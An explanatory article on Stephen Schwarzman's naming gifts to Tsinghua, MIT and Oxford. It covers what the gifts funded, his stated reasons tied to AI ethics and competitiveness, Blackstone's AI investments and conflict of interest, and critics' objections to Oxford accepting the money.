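# Stephen Schwarzman's gifts to Tsinghua, MIT and Oxford and their part in AI ethics

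## The donor, the three gifts and what they paid for

Stephen A. Schwarzman is an American financier who made his fortune from Blackstone, the investment firm he co-founded in 1985 and still runs as chairman and chief executive. Between 2013 and 2019 he announced large naming gifts, donations that fund a building or programme and put the donor's name on it, to three universities. They paid for Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Stephen A. Schwarzman College of Computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities at Oxford. The MIT and Oxford gifts came with plans for work on AI ethics, the study of right and wrong in building and using AI, and journalists have since treated Schwarzman as a patron of the technology.

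Schwarzman had given to libraries and universities before his gifts involved AI. *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities*, the University of Oxford's press release of June 2019, lists $100 million to the New York Public Library in 2007 and $150 million to Yale in 2015 for a campus centre. Blackstone managed more than $500 billion of assets when the release came out.

### Tsinghua: a scholarship fund

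In 2010 Tsinghua's president, Gu Binglin, suggested an international scholars' programme to Schwarzman, who sat on the advisory board of the university's School of Economics and Management. The talks paused until the university's leadership changed. In 2012 Schwarzman put his terms to the next president, Chen Jining. The programme should have its own building, teach in English, last one year and be free for students, and it should include a mentor for each student and travel around China. Schwarzman announced the programme in Beijing in spring 2013 with a personal gift of $100 million, a figure also reported by Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell (2025).

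Schwarzman first aimed to raise $200 million from other donors, and he increased the target several times as the money came in. By October 2018 the fund had reached $578 million, according to MIT News' *MIT reshapes itself to shape the future* (2018). If his own contribution was still $100 million, he had given a little over a sixth of the money for the programme that bears his name. The other donors included the Starr Foundation, an American grant-maker that committed $25 million in 2018, according to its *Schwarzman Scholars at Tsinghua University*.

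The fund pays for the Schwarzman Scholars, a one-year master's programme in global affairs, and for Schwarzman College, where the students live and study. The American architect Robert A. M. Stern designed the college, which opened in 2016 with a first class of 111 students chosen from about 3,000 applicants. Classes have since grown to between 150 and 200 students from China, the United States and more than 40 other countries, according to the Starr Foundation. The building has a library, a 230-seat auditorium and a conference centre, and the student rooms are arranged in groups of eight around a shared lounge.

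Tsinghua University names Xue Lan as the college's dean. He is a scholar of science and technology policy who is also involved in AI governance, the laws, standards, agreements and institutions that steer how AI is built and used. David Pan, a former technology executive who began directing the programme in 2013, is executive dean. The founding dean was the economist David Daokui Li.

Nothing in the stated purpose of this gift concerns AI. The core courses cover leadership, global affairs and China, and Tsinghua says it aims to prepare young leaders to act as a bridge between China and other countries. The scholarship fund was also already two years old when Schwarzman says he first heard the words "artificial intelligence", in 2015, from the Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma. Beltran (2024) reported this account, which Schwarzman gave at a conference in Miami, in *Blackstone CEO Stephen Schwarzman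 sees peril in “not bright” criminals*.

### MIT: a college for computing and AI

MIT announced the second gift on 15 October 2018. Schwarzman gave $350 million towards a plan that MIT expected to cost $1 billion. The university had raised another $300 million from other sources, which left $350 million to raise. The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *MIT Reshapes Itself to Shape the Future* now describes the college as a $1.1 billion commitment, so Schwarzman gave slightly less than a third. The larger figure has always been MIT's own commitment, but it is easy to mistake for Schwarzman's gift because the college bears only his name.

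The plan mainly funded new faculty posts and a reorganisation of the university. MIT promised 50 new posts, which it said would nearly double its academic capability in computing and AI. Half were to sit in the new college. The other 25 were to be joint appointments between the college and other MIT departments, so that a political scientist or a biologist who works with machine learning, for example, could hold a post in both. The college was also to give MIT's five existing schools a shared structure for teaching and research in computing. MIT called this its biggest structural change since the early 1950s, when it set up schools for management and for the humanities and social sciences.

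MIT students already wanted to study computing. According to MIT News, forty per cent of the most recent graduating class had majored in electrical engineering and computer science, alone or combined with another subject.

Working out the details took more than a year. In February 2019 the provost, Martin Schmidt, set up five working groups of faculty, students and staff, including one on the social and ethical implications of computing. They delivered their final reports that August, the same month that the first dean, Dan Huttenlocher, took up his post. Huttenlocher had built up Cornell Tech, a graduate campus in New York. He and his colleagues worked with the School of Engineering to reorganise the electrical engineering and computer science department, held 73 meetings with groups around the university, and released an initial structure for the college in January 2020. The college's new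 building, which MIT had planned to finish in 2022, opened in 2024.

MIT's plan for the college included ethics from the start. The university committed to writing new curricula linking computer science and AI with other disciplines, and to holding forums where people from government, business and journalism would discuss policy. It also promised graduate fellowships in ethics and AI, seed grants for faculty, and fellowships to bring in people from outside the university. A unit called Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing took on this work. It commissions case studies for MIT courses, including technical ones, and funds research through seed grants.

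How much of the $350 million concerns AI depends on what counts as AI. The college covers computing as a whole, from computer science teaching to the use of data in economics, and much of that, but not all, involves AI. Cherwell's description of the gift as money for artificial intelligence research is therefore too narrow. The ethics programme is a smaller part than AI, and MIT did not say how much money it would get when it announced the college.

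### Oxford: a home for the humanities

The Oxford gift came eight months later, in June 2019, when Schwarzman gave £150 million. He added £25 million for the building in March 2022, when the city council approved the plans (University of Oxford, *£25 million uplift for Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities*). Another £10 million followed at the groundbreaking ceremony in February 2023, bringing the total to £185 million (University of Oxford, *Groundbreaking ceremony and additional gift mark start of Schwarzman Centre construction*).

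Beltran, writing in *Fortune* in February 2024, put the total at "over £190 million", or roughly $240 million. The University of Oxford's figure of £185 million looks more reliable. The university stated it in 2023, before her article, and again in 2025 in *Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities opens in Oxford*, and has announced no gift that would account for the difference.

Oxford opened the Schwarzman Centre to its academics on 13 October 2025 and began a public arts programme there in April 2026. The building houses seven faculties together for the first time: philosophy, history, music, English, theology and religion, modern and medieval languages, and linguistics.

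The Oxford building also houses the Institute for Ethics in AI, a new Bodleian library for the humanities, and the Oxford Internet Institute, a department that studies the social effects of digital technology. For the public, it has a 500-seat concert hall, a 250-seat theatre, a smaller experimental theatre, a dance studio, a cinema, exhibition space and a museum for the university's collection of historic musical instruments.

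### The Institute for Ethics in AI

The Institute for Ethics in AI is a research institute within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Oxford pages give different founding dates for it because it was set up in stages. The university announced it with the gift in 2019 and made the first appointments in 2020, and the Institute's own *About the Institute* dates the launch to 2021.

The Institute for Ethics in AI's first team had seven members, whom Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy introduced in *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University’s Institute for Ethics in AI*. They were the director, John Tasioulas (a moral and legal philosopher from King's College London), two associate professors, two postdoctoral fellows and two doctoral students. By March 2022 the institute had eight academics and four doctoral students. In 2026 its staff list, *Institute team*, has fifteen academics (six of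 them postdoctoral fellows), eight doctoral scholars and nine administrators. Of the five academics in the original team, only Carissa Véliz, who works on privacy, is still listed.

Edward Harcourt, a philosopher of ethics and mind, now directs the Institute for Ethics in AI. The Institute first appointed him as interim director for twelve months, according to its announcement, *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director of the Institute*. Its staff list no longer calls him interim. Caroline Green, who works on human rights in health and social care, is director of research. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist whom the Institute calls its founding architect, leads its work on human-centred AI.

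Philosophy is the Institute's main discipline, but a fair part of the staff comes from other fields. Ignacio Cofone is a professor of law who studies how regulation should deal with the less tangible harms of AI. Ekaterina Hertog, a sociologist, holds a joint post with the Oxford Internet Institute. Philipp Koralus directs a laboratory that tries to bring philosophical work on reason and agency into the design of AI systems. The Institute for Ethics in AI says the laboratory produces apps and open-source code as well as papers. Three of the doctoral scholars are in computer science, three in philosophy, one in law and one in population health.

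The postdoctoral fellows' projects give a better idea of the Institute's research than its mission statement does. David Storrs-Fox studies what moral responsibility groups of people and AI agents can bear. Federica Fedorczyk studies how AI is affecting criminal justice. Theodor Nenu works on the questions artificial minds would raise, and Leslye Dias Duran works on children's agency. Little of this is technical work on AI safety, although the Institute includes safety and governance among its subjects.

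Some of the work at the Institute for Ethics in AI is related to research but is not research itself. In March 2025 an Oxford project on generative AI in social care brought 150 people to a summit, including care workers' representatives, academics and people who had received care, and Green led a white paper that followed. When the institute moved into the Schwarzman Centre, it described the summit and a workshop held at Westminster that May on copyright and the provenance of creative work.

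The workshop was part of the Accelerator Fellowship Programme, through which the Institute brings in people from outside Oxford to work on particular projects. The first senior fellows included Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and studies bias in AI systems, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. By October 2026, the programme's *Meet Our Fellows* page listed successors such as Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. It also listed artists, an official of a domestic workers' alliance and a researcher from Save the Children.

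Two examples from the autumn of 2026 show what the fellows do. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, Yuval Shany, an international lawyer and one of the first senior fellows, wrote about the UN Human Rights Council's 6 October resolution on AI. The programme also convened a 100-place conference at the Palace of Westminster for 20 November, on governance and worker voice inside the leading AI laboratories. Its partner was a labour centre at Harvard Law School, where Isabelle Ferreras, a current fellow, is a senior research associate. In *AI: Worker Voice as Critical Internal Condition*, the coordinator, Democratic Intelligence, advertised the event as fully booked.

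### How much of the Oxford money went to AI ethics

Press reports give incompatible accounts of what the Oxford gift paid for. ITPro's *Oxford University accepts £150m for AI ethics research* assigned the whole sum to AI ethics in its headline, and its text said the money would build an institute for the subject. The Standard's *New Oxford academic centre symbolises UKs big donor era* said the full £185 million paid for the Centre. The Independent was more careful in 2019, reporting that part of the donation would fund the institute.

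The university's account supports that wording. In 2019 it listed the Institute alongside a humanities building with a library and performance halls, and academic posts and scholarships that the investment would allow it to add. Oxford has not said in its 2019, 2022, 2023 or 2025 announcements how much of the money went to each purpose, so no percentage for AI ethics has a published basis.

The engineering trade body ACE put the cost of the building at around £170 million in *Laing O’Rourke to deliver £170m Oxford University facility* (2022), when Oxford appointed the contractor. If Schwarzman's money covered all of that and the cost never changed, £15 million would remain for everything else. The actual remainder could be larger or smaller. Oxford launched a fundraising campaign for the building and its programmes alongside the 2019 gift, and the concert hall carries the name Sohmen, which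 suggests that at least one other donor contributed. Money from other donors would free more of Schwarzman's for posts, scholarships or the Institute. Building costs may also have risen after 2022, which would leave less. Even so, the cost of the building makes it hard to believe that most of the gift went on AI ethics.

The Institute's share of the gift cannot be estimated from its present size either, because other donors pay for some of it. Koralus holds the McCord professorship, and one of the doctoral scholars has an award named after the investment firm Baillie Gifford. The Institute acknowledges that it owes its launch to the gift, and its founding money probably came out of the original £150 million. Oxford tied the £25 million of 2022 to the building and announced the £10 million of 2023 as construction began.

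The same uncertainty affects a larger figure. Beltran, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, wrote that Schwarzman had given about $500 million to AI education and research, including the MIT and Oxford gifts. By her own figures, those two gifts add up to about $590 million. If all $350 million of the MIT money counts as AI, roughly $150 million must still come from elsewhere. The only other AI gift on record from those years is $5 million to Harvard Business School in 2018, for case studies and other programming on what AI means for business. Most of the remainder would have to come from the Oxford gift, which would mean counting more than half of the money for a humanities building as spending on AI.

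| | Tsinghua | MIT | Oxford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of announcement | 2013 | 2018 | 2019 |
| Schwarzman's gift | $100 million | $350 million | £150 million, later £185 million |
| Wider fund or plan | About $575 million, mostly from other donors | $1 billion, later $1.1 billion | No overall total; building reported at about £170 million |
| Main result | Schwarzman College and a master's programme in global affairs | College of Computing, 50 faculty posts and a building | Humanities centre and the Institute for Ethics in AI |
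| Opening | 2016 | 2019; building in 2024 | Institute in 2021; Centre in 2025 |
| Part concerned with AI | None in its stated purpose | Much of the college; no separate sum for ethics | The Institute; no published share |

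## The reasons Schwarzman gave for the gifts

Schwarzman did not present the three gifts as parts of one plan when he made them. He first cited AI when explaining the MIT gift, five years after he announced the Tsinghua programme. At Oxford, he added AI to a building project the university had already proposed. In later statements he grouped the MIT and Oxford gifts as AI projects and described Tsinghua separately.

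### Tsinghua: understanding between China and other countries

Tsinghua first approached Schwarzman because it wanted more international students, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *No. 23* (2014). In an interview with Fortune (2014), he said the university had wanted him to do something for its hundredth anniversary. He also mentioned a business connection to China, whose government had bought 9.9 per cent of Blackstone's stock when the firm went public in 2007.

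Schwarzman settled on a diplomatic purpose for the programme. At its opening ceremony, he said the scholars would foster friendship and collaboration in a shrinking world. The speech, *Stephen Schwarzman’s remarks from the Schwarzman Scholars inaugural convocation* (2016), also cites the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, who has warned that other countries often meet a nation's rapid rise with fear and conflict. Schwarzman hoped that people who had studied together in Beijing would make such a conflict less likely.

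Schwarzman does not seem to have been looking for a technology project in 2013, when he announced the Tsinghua gift. That year he turned down a proposal from Yale's president to support scientific research at the university, the Yale Daily News (2018) reported after the MIT gift. A single refusal is weak evidence, but it fits his own account of coming to AI late.

### The conversation with Jack Ma

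Schwarzman traces his interest in AI to a bus ride in Beijing in 2015, when he sat next to Jack Ma. According to the fullest account, Forbes' *Why Blackstone Cofounder Steve Schwarzman Donated $188 Million To Support The Humanities* (June 2019), the two men talked for 90 minutes in heavy traffic. Ma told him that the effects of AI would be astonishing and that it could cause huge unemployment as machines replaced people.

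Schwarzman then asked American technology executives about AI and got very different answers. Beltran reported that Elon Musk was very cautious, Bill Gates was somewhere in the middle, and Ginni Rometty, who then ran IBM, was very enthusiastic. Schwarzman said the disagreement made him want to learn more.

In 2019 he told the story to explain his gifts. In October 2026 he told Bloomberg Television that the same conversation had led to Blackstone's large investments in AI, according to *黑石CEO揭秘AI投资转折点* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 金融界. He said he had no idea at the time what Ma was talking about. The conversation could easily have led to both the gifts and the investments, so by his own account his interest in AI as a donor and as an investor has the same origin.

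### MIT: American competitiveness, joined to ethics

About a year after the bus ride, at a meeting about the Schwarzman Scholars, Schwarzman asked MIT's president, Rafael Reif, why AI had not taken off yet. Reif replied that computers were only just becoming powerful enough to put the theory into practice, The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024. On fundraising trips to China in 2017 and 2018, Schwarzman saw how quickly companies there were adopting AI, including a used-car seller that evaluated its fleet with it. He told the newspaper he was concerned that the United States was falling behind.

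Reif's plan to add computing posts across the university appealed to Schwarzman partly because other American universities would have to respond if MIT moved first. Schwarzman also pushed for the project. The Chronicle of Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that the gift began with Reif listening to a pitch, and Schwarzman said he had encouraged MIT to think bigger.

At the college's launch in February 2019, Schwarzman said his trips to China had made him want to boost American competitiveness, according to MIT News' *For founders of new college of computing, the human element is paramount*. He also said it would always be important to focus on workers displaced by technology. He was concerned about security too, and told Forbes that quantum computers, which may be able to break today's encryption, could let an attacker destroy a banking system or an electric grid.

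A month before the launch, Schwarzman (2019) made a fuller argument in the Washington Post, under the headline *Can we make artificial intelligence ethical?* He wrote that the United States must remain the "lead player" in AI to secure its economic future, but he thought people paid too much attention to making the technology more powerful and too little to its effects. He said companies should take the lead on issues such as biased algorithms, privacy, when to tell customers that they are dealing with AI, and employees' fears for their jobs. He gave the example of trucking, where self-driving vehicles could affect at least 3.5 million people in the United States, and said an ethical approach would look for new opportunities for them.

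Schwarzman involved a university because he believed companies could not settle these questions alone. He described universities as full of critical thinkers and protected from short-term market pressures. He also wanted the federal government to spend much more on AI and do more to coordinate work on ethics and jobs. He called this collaborative model "the key reason" for his support of the MIT college. He ended by connecting ethics to competition, saying that training more young people to think critically about AI would help guarantee American leadership.

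That last step is the weakest part of the article. People who think critically about AI may well build products that the public trusts more, which would help American companies. They may also conclude that a company should delay or withhold a product, and Schwarzman did not say what should happen then.

### Oxford: preparing for harm in advance

Oxford's vice-chancellor, Louise Richardson, brought Schwarzman a proposal for a humanities building in December 2017. He told Forbes that it was not ambitious enough and that the performance venues were too small. Richardson told him the university had reduced its plans because it was worried about raising the money, and he asked her to come back with a plan for what Oxford really needed. During these talks, Schwarzman suggested that Oxford's humanities departments could study the ethics of AI. Oxford hesitated at first but came to like the idea.

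The Wall Street Journal gave a slightly different account in 2024, in which Schwarzman was considering a humanities centre with an AI ethics programme and picked Oxford for its philosophy department. The 2019 account is probably closer to what happened, because Schwarzman gave it himself at the time of the gift. He gave Fox Business the same account that year, saying that Oxford had proposed the building to him. He thought the building was a good idea, but found it "really compelling" that the university's knowledge of people and culture could help people decide how to introduce and regulate AI.

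Schwarzman gave two main reasons why this work was urgent. First, he told the BBC that most governments were "utterly unprepared" for AI and would have to rely on universities such as Oxford to help them think it through, as ITPro reported. Second, he told the Associated Press that computer scientists had built the internet because they found it fun and interesting, and had not thought enough about harms such as cyberbullying and fake news. Kirka (2019), in *US CEO hands Oxford University $189 million for AI studies*, quoted him as saying that nobody wanted to go through that again.

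Unemployment was the harm from AI that Schwarzman mentioned most often. He told Forbes that job losses would reduce tax revenue, raise social costs and change how people vote, and that this could endanger liberal democracy. He said that most laws follow a crisis, but this crisis was predictable, so governments should act before it came. On Fox Business he called for governments, university ethicists, researchers and companies to "referee" which AI technologies to introduce, when and how. He compared AI to nuclear technology, which countries use peacefully but do not allow to spread to anyone who wants it.

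The comparison with the internet is a good reason to study AI's harms early. It is a weaker reason to expect much from a philosophy institute, because academics can advise regulators but can't stop a company from releasing a product. Schwarzman seems to have accepted this, since he also wanted governments and companies involved.

### The "global compact" of 2020

By July 2020 Schwarzman was calling for a "global compact" on how countries research, introduce and deploy AI. He proposed it in *Amid tech change, world must maximize AI's benefits, minimize its risks* (Schwarzman, 2020), an article in China Daily, an English-language newspaper owned by the Chinese state. He did not mention his gifts, so the article is evidence of his views on policy and only indirectly of his reasons for giving.

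He based the compact on five principles that he said organisations around the world were already converging on:

- Transparency: people can explain and audit an AI system's decisions, and oversee it.
- Fairness: the technology does not worsen inequality or discrimination.
- Safety and security: AI causes no foreseeable or unintentional harm and resists tampering.
- Responsibility: someone is accountable when a system's decision goes wrong, and must put it right where appropriate.
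- Privacy: systems disclose how they use people's data, and people can withdraw permission.

Schwarzman said countries were mostly developing AI separately. He worried more about the idea that AI is a zero-sum game, in which one country can gain only what another loses, because that idea discouraged cooperation and could slow useful advances. He wanted countries to share their best practices in health care, education and manufacturing, and to regulate autonomous weapons together. He thought principles should lead to commitments, then agreements, and eventually international laws with consequences for countries that broke them. He cited the agreements on nuclear and biological weapons as a precedent.

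| | Washington Post, January 2019 | China Daily, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | The United States leads in AI and prepares for its effects | All countries share the benefits and limit the risks |
| Other countries | Competitors that are investing heavily | Partners that should share what they learn |
| Who should act | Companies, universities and the US government | Companies, universities and technologists, with their own government and later with others |
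| Ethical concerns | Bias, disclosure, privacy and jobs | The five principles, with retraining for people who lose jobs |
| Rules | Drawn from ethics, law and international relations; no treaty proposed | A global compact, then binding international law |

Schwarzman raised similar ethical concerns in the two articles. They differ most in how he described other countries, and each version suited its readers. He did not mention American leadership in China Daily, or a compact in the Washington Post.

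Schwarzman also raised the idea of cooperation with audiences outside China. In 2019 he told Fox Business viewers that large Chinese institutions had contacted Western ones about how to introduce and control AI. In Miami in 2024, according to Beltran, he talked about a supranational body to oversee AI and warned that major countries could "make a real mess elsewhere" if they did not cooperate. He also continued to work for American competitiveness. The Wall Street Journal reported that he helped behind the scenes to pass the Chips and Science Act of 2022 and was particularly interested in its funding for AI and quantum computing.

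### Whether leading a race and sharing rules conflict

The best case for Schwarzman's position is that countries can compete over the technology and still agree on limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Shared rules can make competition safer, because a company or country that tests its systems carefully does not fall behind rivals that must run the same tests. A country with a strong AI industry also has more influence over the rules. And the benefits of AI are not zero-sum. If an American laboratory uses AI to find a new drug, Chinese patients can benefit from it.

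This case works for some of his proposals. Countries can agree on who is accountable for an AI system's mistakes without giving away any technical advantage. It works less well for sharing best practices, which could help a competitor catch up, and for audits that might expose how a system works. Leadership is also zero-sum, even if the benefits of AI are not, because only one country can be first.

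The two positions are compatible unless an international agreement would require the United States to slow down or give up part of its lead. Schwarzman has not said which he would choose in that case. His choice matters because countries are most likely to break an agreement when keeping it would mean losing their advantage.

### Two AI programmes, and a plan for a larger foundation

In January 2020, between the two articles, Schwarzman joined the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. In his letter, *Stephen A. Schwarzman* (2020), he wrote that he had funded "two large-scale programs related to AI": the MIT college, to advance the study of AI across disciplines, and the Oxford centre, to look at the issues through the humanities. He discussed the Schwarzman Scholars in a separate paragraph, as a way to improve connections between China and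 other countries.

The Tsinghua programme led in practice to the AI gifts, though Schwarzman had not planned this. He met Reif through the programme, and raising money for it took him to China, where he met AI entrepreneurs. Even the MIT and Oxford gifts became a pair only after Oxford had asked him for something else.

He may now be planning his giving more deliberately. Lake (2026), in *Blackstone mogul warned of ‘urgent need’ for AI preparedness*, summarised documents about his foundation that the Wall Street Journal had obtained. According to the documents, Schwarzman wants to make the foundation one of the ten largest in the United States, with a focus on AI and education, and to leave it a "substantial majority" of his fortune when he dies. Bloomberg estimated that fortune at $47.8 billion in February 2026. The foundation had $65 million in assets in 2024, less than a fifth of what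 he gave MIT, so it has yet to receive nearly all of the planned money.

The Stephen A. Schwarzman Foundation had already hired an executive director, Melissa Román Burch. Its December 2025 announcement quoted Schwarzman as saying he wanted the foundation to be "a major philanthropic force in the decades ahead". Burch described its interests as education, culture, innovation and civic life, which is broader than AI. The most recent report on the plan appears to be from June 2026. *Stephen Schwarzman’s grandfather inspired the Blackstone billionaire’s philanthropy* (Lake, 2026) repeated the goal but gave no new gift or timetable.

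### Blackstone's own stake in AI

Schwarzman's firm, Blackstone, has a large financial stake in AI. *Blackstone går all in på AI* (Stenlund, 2026) reported that its data-centre portfolio is worth about $200 billion. The portfolio includes AirTrunk, an Asia-Pacific company that Blackstone agreed to buy in 2024, according to Fortune's *Stephen Schwarzman*.

Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, described other investments in an August article on the Chinese site 中金在线, *资管巨头黑石总裁Jon Gray：我们正在加大对AI全生态链的投资* (2026). In May the firm put $5 billion into a joint venture with Google, which supplies the AI chips. The venture expects to have 500 megawatts of computing capacity running in 2027. In July Blackstone and Anthropic launched Ode, a company that helps businesses use Anthropic's Claude models. Blackstone also holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. In November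 Gray said that the industry would need to raise more equity to meet demand for AI, according to Reuters' *Blackstone president says more tech sector fundraising ahead to keep up with* (2026).

Schwarzman benefits personally from these investments. He owns about 20 per cent of Blackstone, and dividends on those shares made up most of the $1.24 billion he received in 2025, Lake reported. He also told bankers in October 2025 that all the companies Blackstone controls had to engage with AI or risk losing business to competitors, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Community Bank Conference* (2025).

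Schwarzman has a conflict of interest, because he funds research into how society should control AI and could lose money if governments adopt strict controls. This is a good reason to be careful with his views on regulation. For example, his five principles mostly put duties on the companies that build and use AI systems, and would do little to restrict the data centres that Blackstone owns.

The conflict does not show that he made the gifts to help Blackstone. Gray dates the firm's AI investments to its $10 billion purchase of the data-centre company QTS in 2021, according to 星島頭條's *馬雲11年前巴士上一席話 啟發黑石創辦人押注AI 斥百億美元布局數據中心* (2026). Schwarzman had announced the MIT and Oxford gifts by then, although he added to the Oxford gift afterwards. Blackstone had some interest in the technology earlier. It hired its first data scientist in 2015, and at the MIT launch Schwarzman told Bloomberg, in *Schwarzman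 Dances to AI Beat After $350 Million Gift to MIT*, that its use of data sets was a lasting competitive advantage. But its stake then was much smaller than it is now. The conflict also does not show that either university changed its research to suit him.

Neither Schwarzman nor Blackstone appears to have replied publicly to the concern about a conflict of interest. Blackstone and the foundation did not answer Fortune's request for comment in February 2026, but Lake was writing about the foundation's growth. In the October 2026 Bloomberg interview, Schwarzman responded to a different worry, that investors are spending too much on AI. 金融界 reported that he compared AI to the light bulb, which needed an electricity grid that took about 40 years to build.

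In 2019, Schwarzman argued that universities are the right place to study AI ethics because market pressures affect them less. This is the closest he came to explaining why he paid universities to do this work instead of doing it at Blackstone. His argument is reasonable as long as the university chooses its own researchers and questions.

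## How the universities accepted the money and answered critics

Critics at Oxford and MIT soon questioned whether the universities should have accepted Schwarzman's gifts. They objected to how Blackstone makes its money, his work for Donald Trump and the secrecy of the negotiations. Both universities kept the gifts and put his name on the buildings.

### How Oxford approved the gift

Jacob (2019) described Oxford's decision in detail in *Too Close for Comfort*, published in the student magazine The Isis. He belonged to a group that had signed an open letter against the gift. He wrote that the negotiations took three years, but Schwarzman said the vice-chancellor, Louise Richardson, approached him only eighteen months before the announcement. Jacob may have included Oxford's preparations in the three years.

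A non-disclosure agreement covers the negotiations over the donation to Oxford. Oxford said it had to keep the donation confidential until the university, including its governing Council, had approved and signed it, according to Cherwell's *‘Oxford Against Schwarzman’ anticipates billionaire’s arrival with new call to action*.

Oxford also referred the gift to its Committee to Review Donations and Research Funding, which carries out due diligence on donors. Under the current regulations (University of Oxford, *Committee to Review Donations and Research Funding*, 2009), Council appoints the chair, up to two outsiders with business expertise, and five members of the university who represent its academic divisions. The chair of the colleges' joint body also has a seat. The committee reports to Council once a year and can refer difficult cases to it.

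The committee's guidelines at the time dated from 2016, and Christ Church, an Oxford college that adopted them, reproduces them in its *Ethical Gift Giving Policy* (2020). They required Oxford to reject the proceeds of crime. In less clear cases, Oxford had to consider whether the money came from unethical activity, whether it would link the university to someone with very bad publicity, and whether it might limit academic freedom. Oxford would consider money from a donor with a "tarnished" reputation if the behaviour that tarnished it had clearly ceased. In 2019, Blackstone was still running the businesses that critics objected to. If the committee followed its guidelines, it presumably decided that these businesses had not tarnished Schwarzman's reputation.

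Oxford announced Schwarzman's gift on 19 June 2019, when students were sitting exams and academics were marking them. Consultation on the building came afterwards. The campaign group Oxford Against Schwarzman counted three meetings, two in the summer and one in October that only seven people attended. Workers' Weekly reprinted the group's statement in *No to the "Stephen A Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities" at Oxford* (2020).

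Oxford replied that it had discussed a humanities building for more than a decade, that academics from across its divisions sat on the committee, and that it had involved some students before the announcement. But Jacob reported that Oxford did not consult faculty members about the donor until after it announced the gift.

The campaigners asked for the vetting documents through the Student Union, and Oxford refused. A spokesperson said that publication could damage the university's relationship with a person it had vetted and deter future donors, according to Cherwell's *UCU calls for donation transparency*. Jacob quoted another reason from the refusal letter, that disclosure would put Oxford at a disadvantage against universities competing for the same money.

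These are fair reasons for withholding the committee's opinion of a donor, since few rich people would want a university to publish its doubts about them. They are weaker reasons for withholding an account of the steps the committee took. The UK Information Commissioner's Office accepted Oxford's commercial argument in a separate case about anonymous donations, *University of Oxford* (2024), but that decision does not settle what Oxford should publish about a donor whose name is on the building.

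### The campaign at Oxford

The open letter had 42 signatories when Cherwell's *Billionaire’s Oxford donation sparks protest* appeared in September 2019. The Yale Daily News later counted 94, including 23 faculty members, 29 students and 19 alumni, and the total eventually passed 100. The signatories wrote that Oxford would build the centre from the "exploitation and disenfranchisement of vulnerable people" and demanded details of the due diligence. Common Ground, one of the groups that signed, wanted Oxford to reject the money.

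Early in 2020 the Oxford branch of the University and College Union, which represents lecturers, said the gift contradicted the university's aims on equality and climate change. It asked for an elected body of staff, students, alumni and local representatives to consider donations, and for Oxford to explain how it would govern the Institute for Ethics in AI.

Oxford's standard reply was that Schwarzman had passed "rigorous due diligence procedures", and that its policies did not allow gifts to influence academic freedom or content. Asked on BBC radio about people who might be uncomfortable with Schwarzman's ties to Trump, Richardson said she imagined there would be very few. The Evening Times also quoted her asking whether Oxford should really "turn down the biggest gift in modern times".

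Her question has some force, because Oxford had wanted the building for years and had no other money for it. But the same argument would justify almost any large enough gift. It explains why Oxford wanted the money but does not address whether the donor was acceptable.

### The charges about housing

The campaigners' most detailed evidence came from a United Nations (2019) letter sent to Schwarzman on 22 March, three months before Oxford announced the gift. Leilani Farha, the UN special rapporteur on adequate housing, wrote it with Surya Deva, who chaired a UN working group on business and human rights. They argued that Blackstone treated homes as financial assets at the expense of tenants. Much of the letter concerned Invitation Homes, which Blackstone had created and which rented out about 82,000 houses in the United States. Blackstone replied three days later that the letter contained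 "numerous false claims".

| Subject | Farha and Deva's charge | Blackstone's reply |
|---|---|---|
| American rents | Invitation Homes raised rents by 7% in the western states, while rents in Los Angeles rose by 3.9% | The comparison mixes different places and kinds of home; the company has to charge market rents |
| Evictions | The company filed for eviction against 10% of its tenants in Charlotte, North Carolina, in 2013 | Most tenants who receive late-payment notices stay in their homes |
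| Sweden | Rents rose by up to 50% after renovations, and tenants had to leave | Swedish rules on rents and leases make this impossible |
| Czech Republic | Tenants in one building, mostly Roma, faced eviction so that it could become housing for older people | The company was not converting any building in that city for this purpose |
| California | Blackstone partners gave at least $6.2 million to help defeat a measure that would have let cities expand rent control | The measure would have discouraged building, and voters rejected it |

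Blackstone was right to object to the rent comparison, which set one city against a whole region and used figures from different parts of the year. Its reply about market power is less convincing. It said that Invitation Homes could not affect rents because it owned only 0.5 per cent of American single-family rentals. But a landlord with a small national share can still affect rents in a neighbourhood where it owns many homes, and Farha and Deva pointed to parts of Los Angeles where the largest rental companies owned more than 15 per cent of the homes.

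The legal scholar Birchall, in *Human Rights on the Altar of the Market*, accepted that Blackstone had broken no domestic law and had no monopoly. He concluded that the law allowed companies to make housing less affordable, and noted that the United States has not ratified the main treaty containing a right to housing. On his reading, Blackstone can be right about the law while tenants are still worse off. Oxford's guidelines covered this possibility because they included unethical activity as well as crime.

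### The Amazon and Donald Trump

In August 2019, two months after the Oxford announcement, The Intercept's *A Top Financier of Trump and McConnell Is a Driving Force Behind* connected Schwarzman to deforestation in the Amazon. The Brazilian company Hidrovias ran a river terminal for soybeans and grain at Miritituba, which farmers reached by the BR-163 highway. Blackstone owned 9.3 per cent of Hidrovias directly. Pátria, an investment firm that Hidrovias described as Blackstone's partner, owned another 55.8 per cent.

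Blackstone (2019) called the allegations "blatantly wrong and irresponsible". It said the Brazilian government ran the highway and Hidrovias had no interest in it. It added that Hidrovias shipped only for traders who refused soy from illegally cleared land, and that its port took about 90,000 trucks a year off the road. Funds managed by Blackstone sold their last Hidrovias shares in May 2021.

This answers the charge about owning the road better than the one about the terminal. The International Finance Corporation, a World Bank affiliate that supported the project, had warned that cheaper transport would probably encourage farmers to clear more land. But it judged the port's own contribution marginal, because other ports and the paving of the highway were already reducing costs. Blackstone's denial was therefore too broad, although "driving force" also seems too strong.

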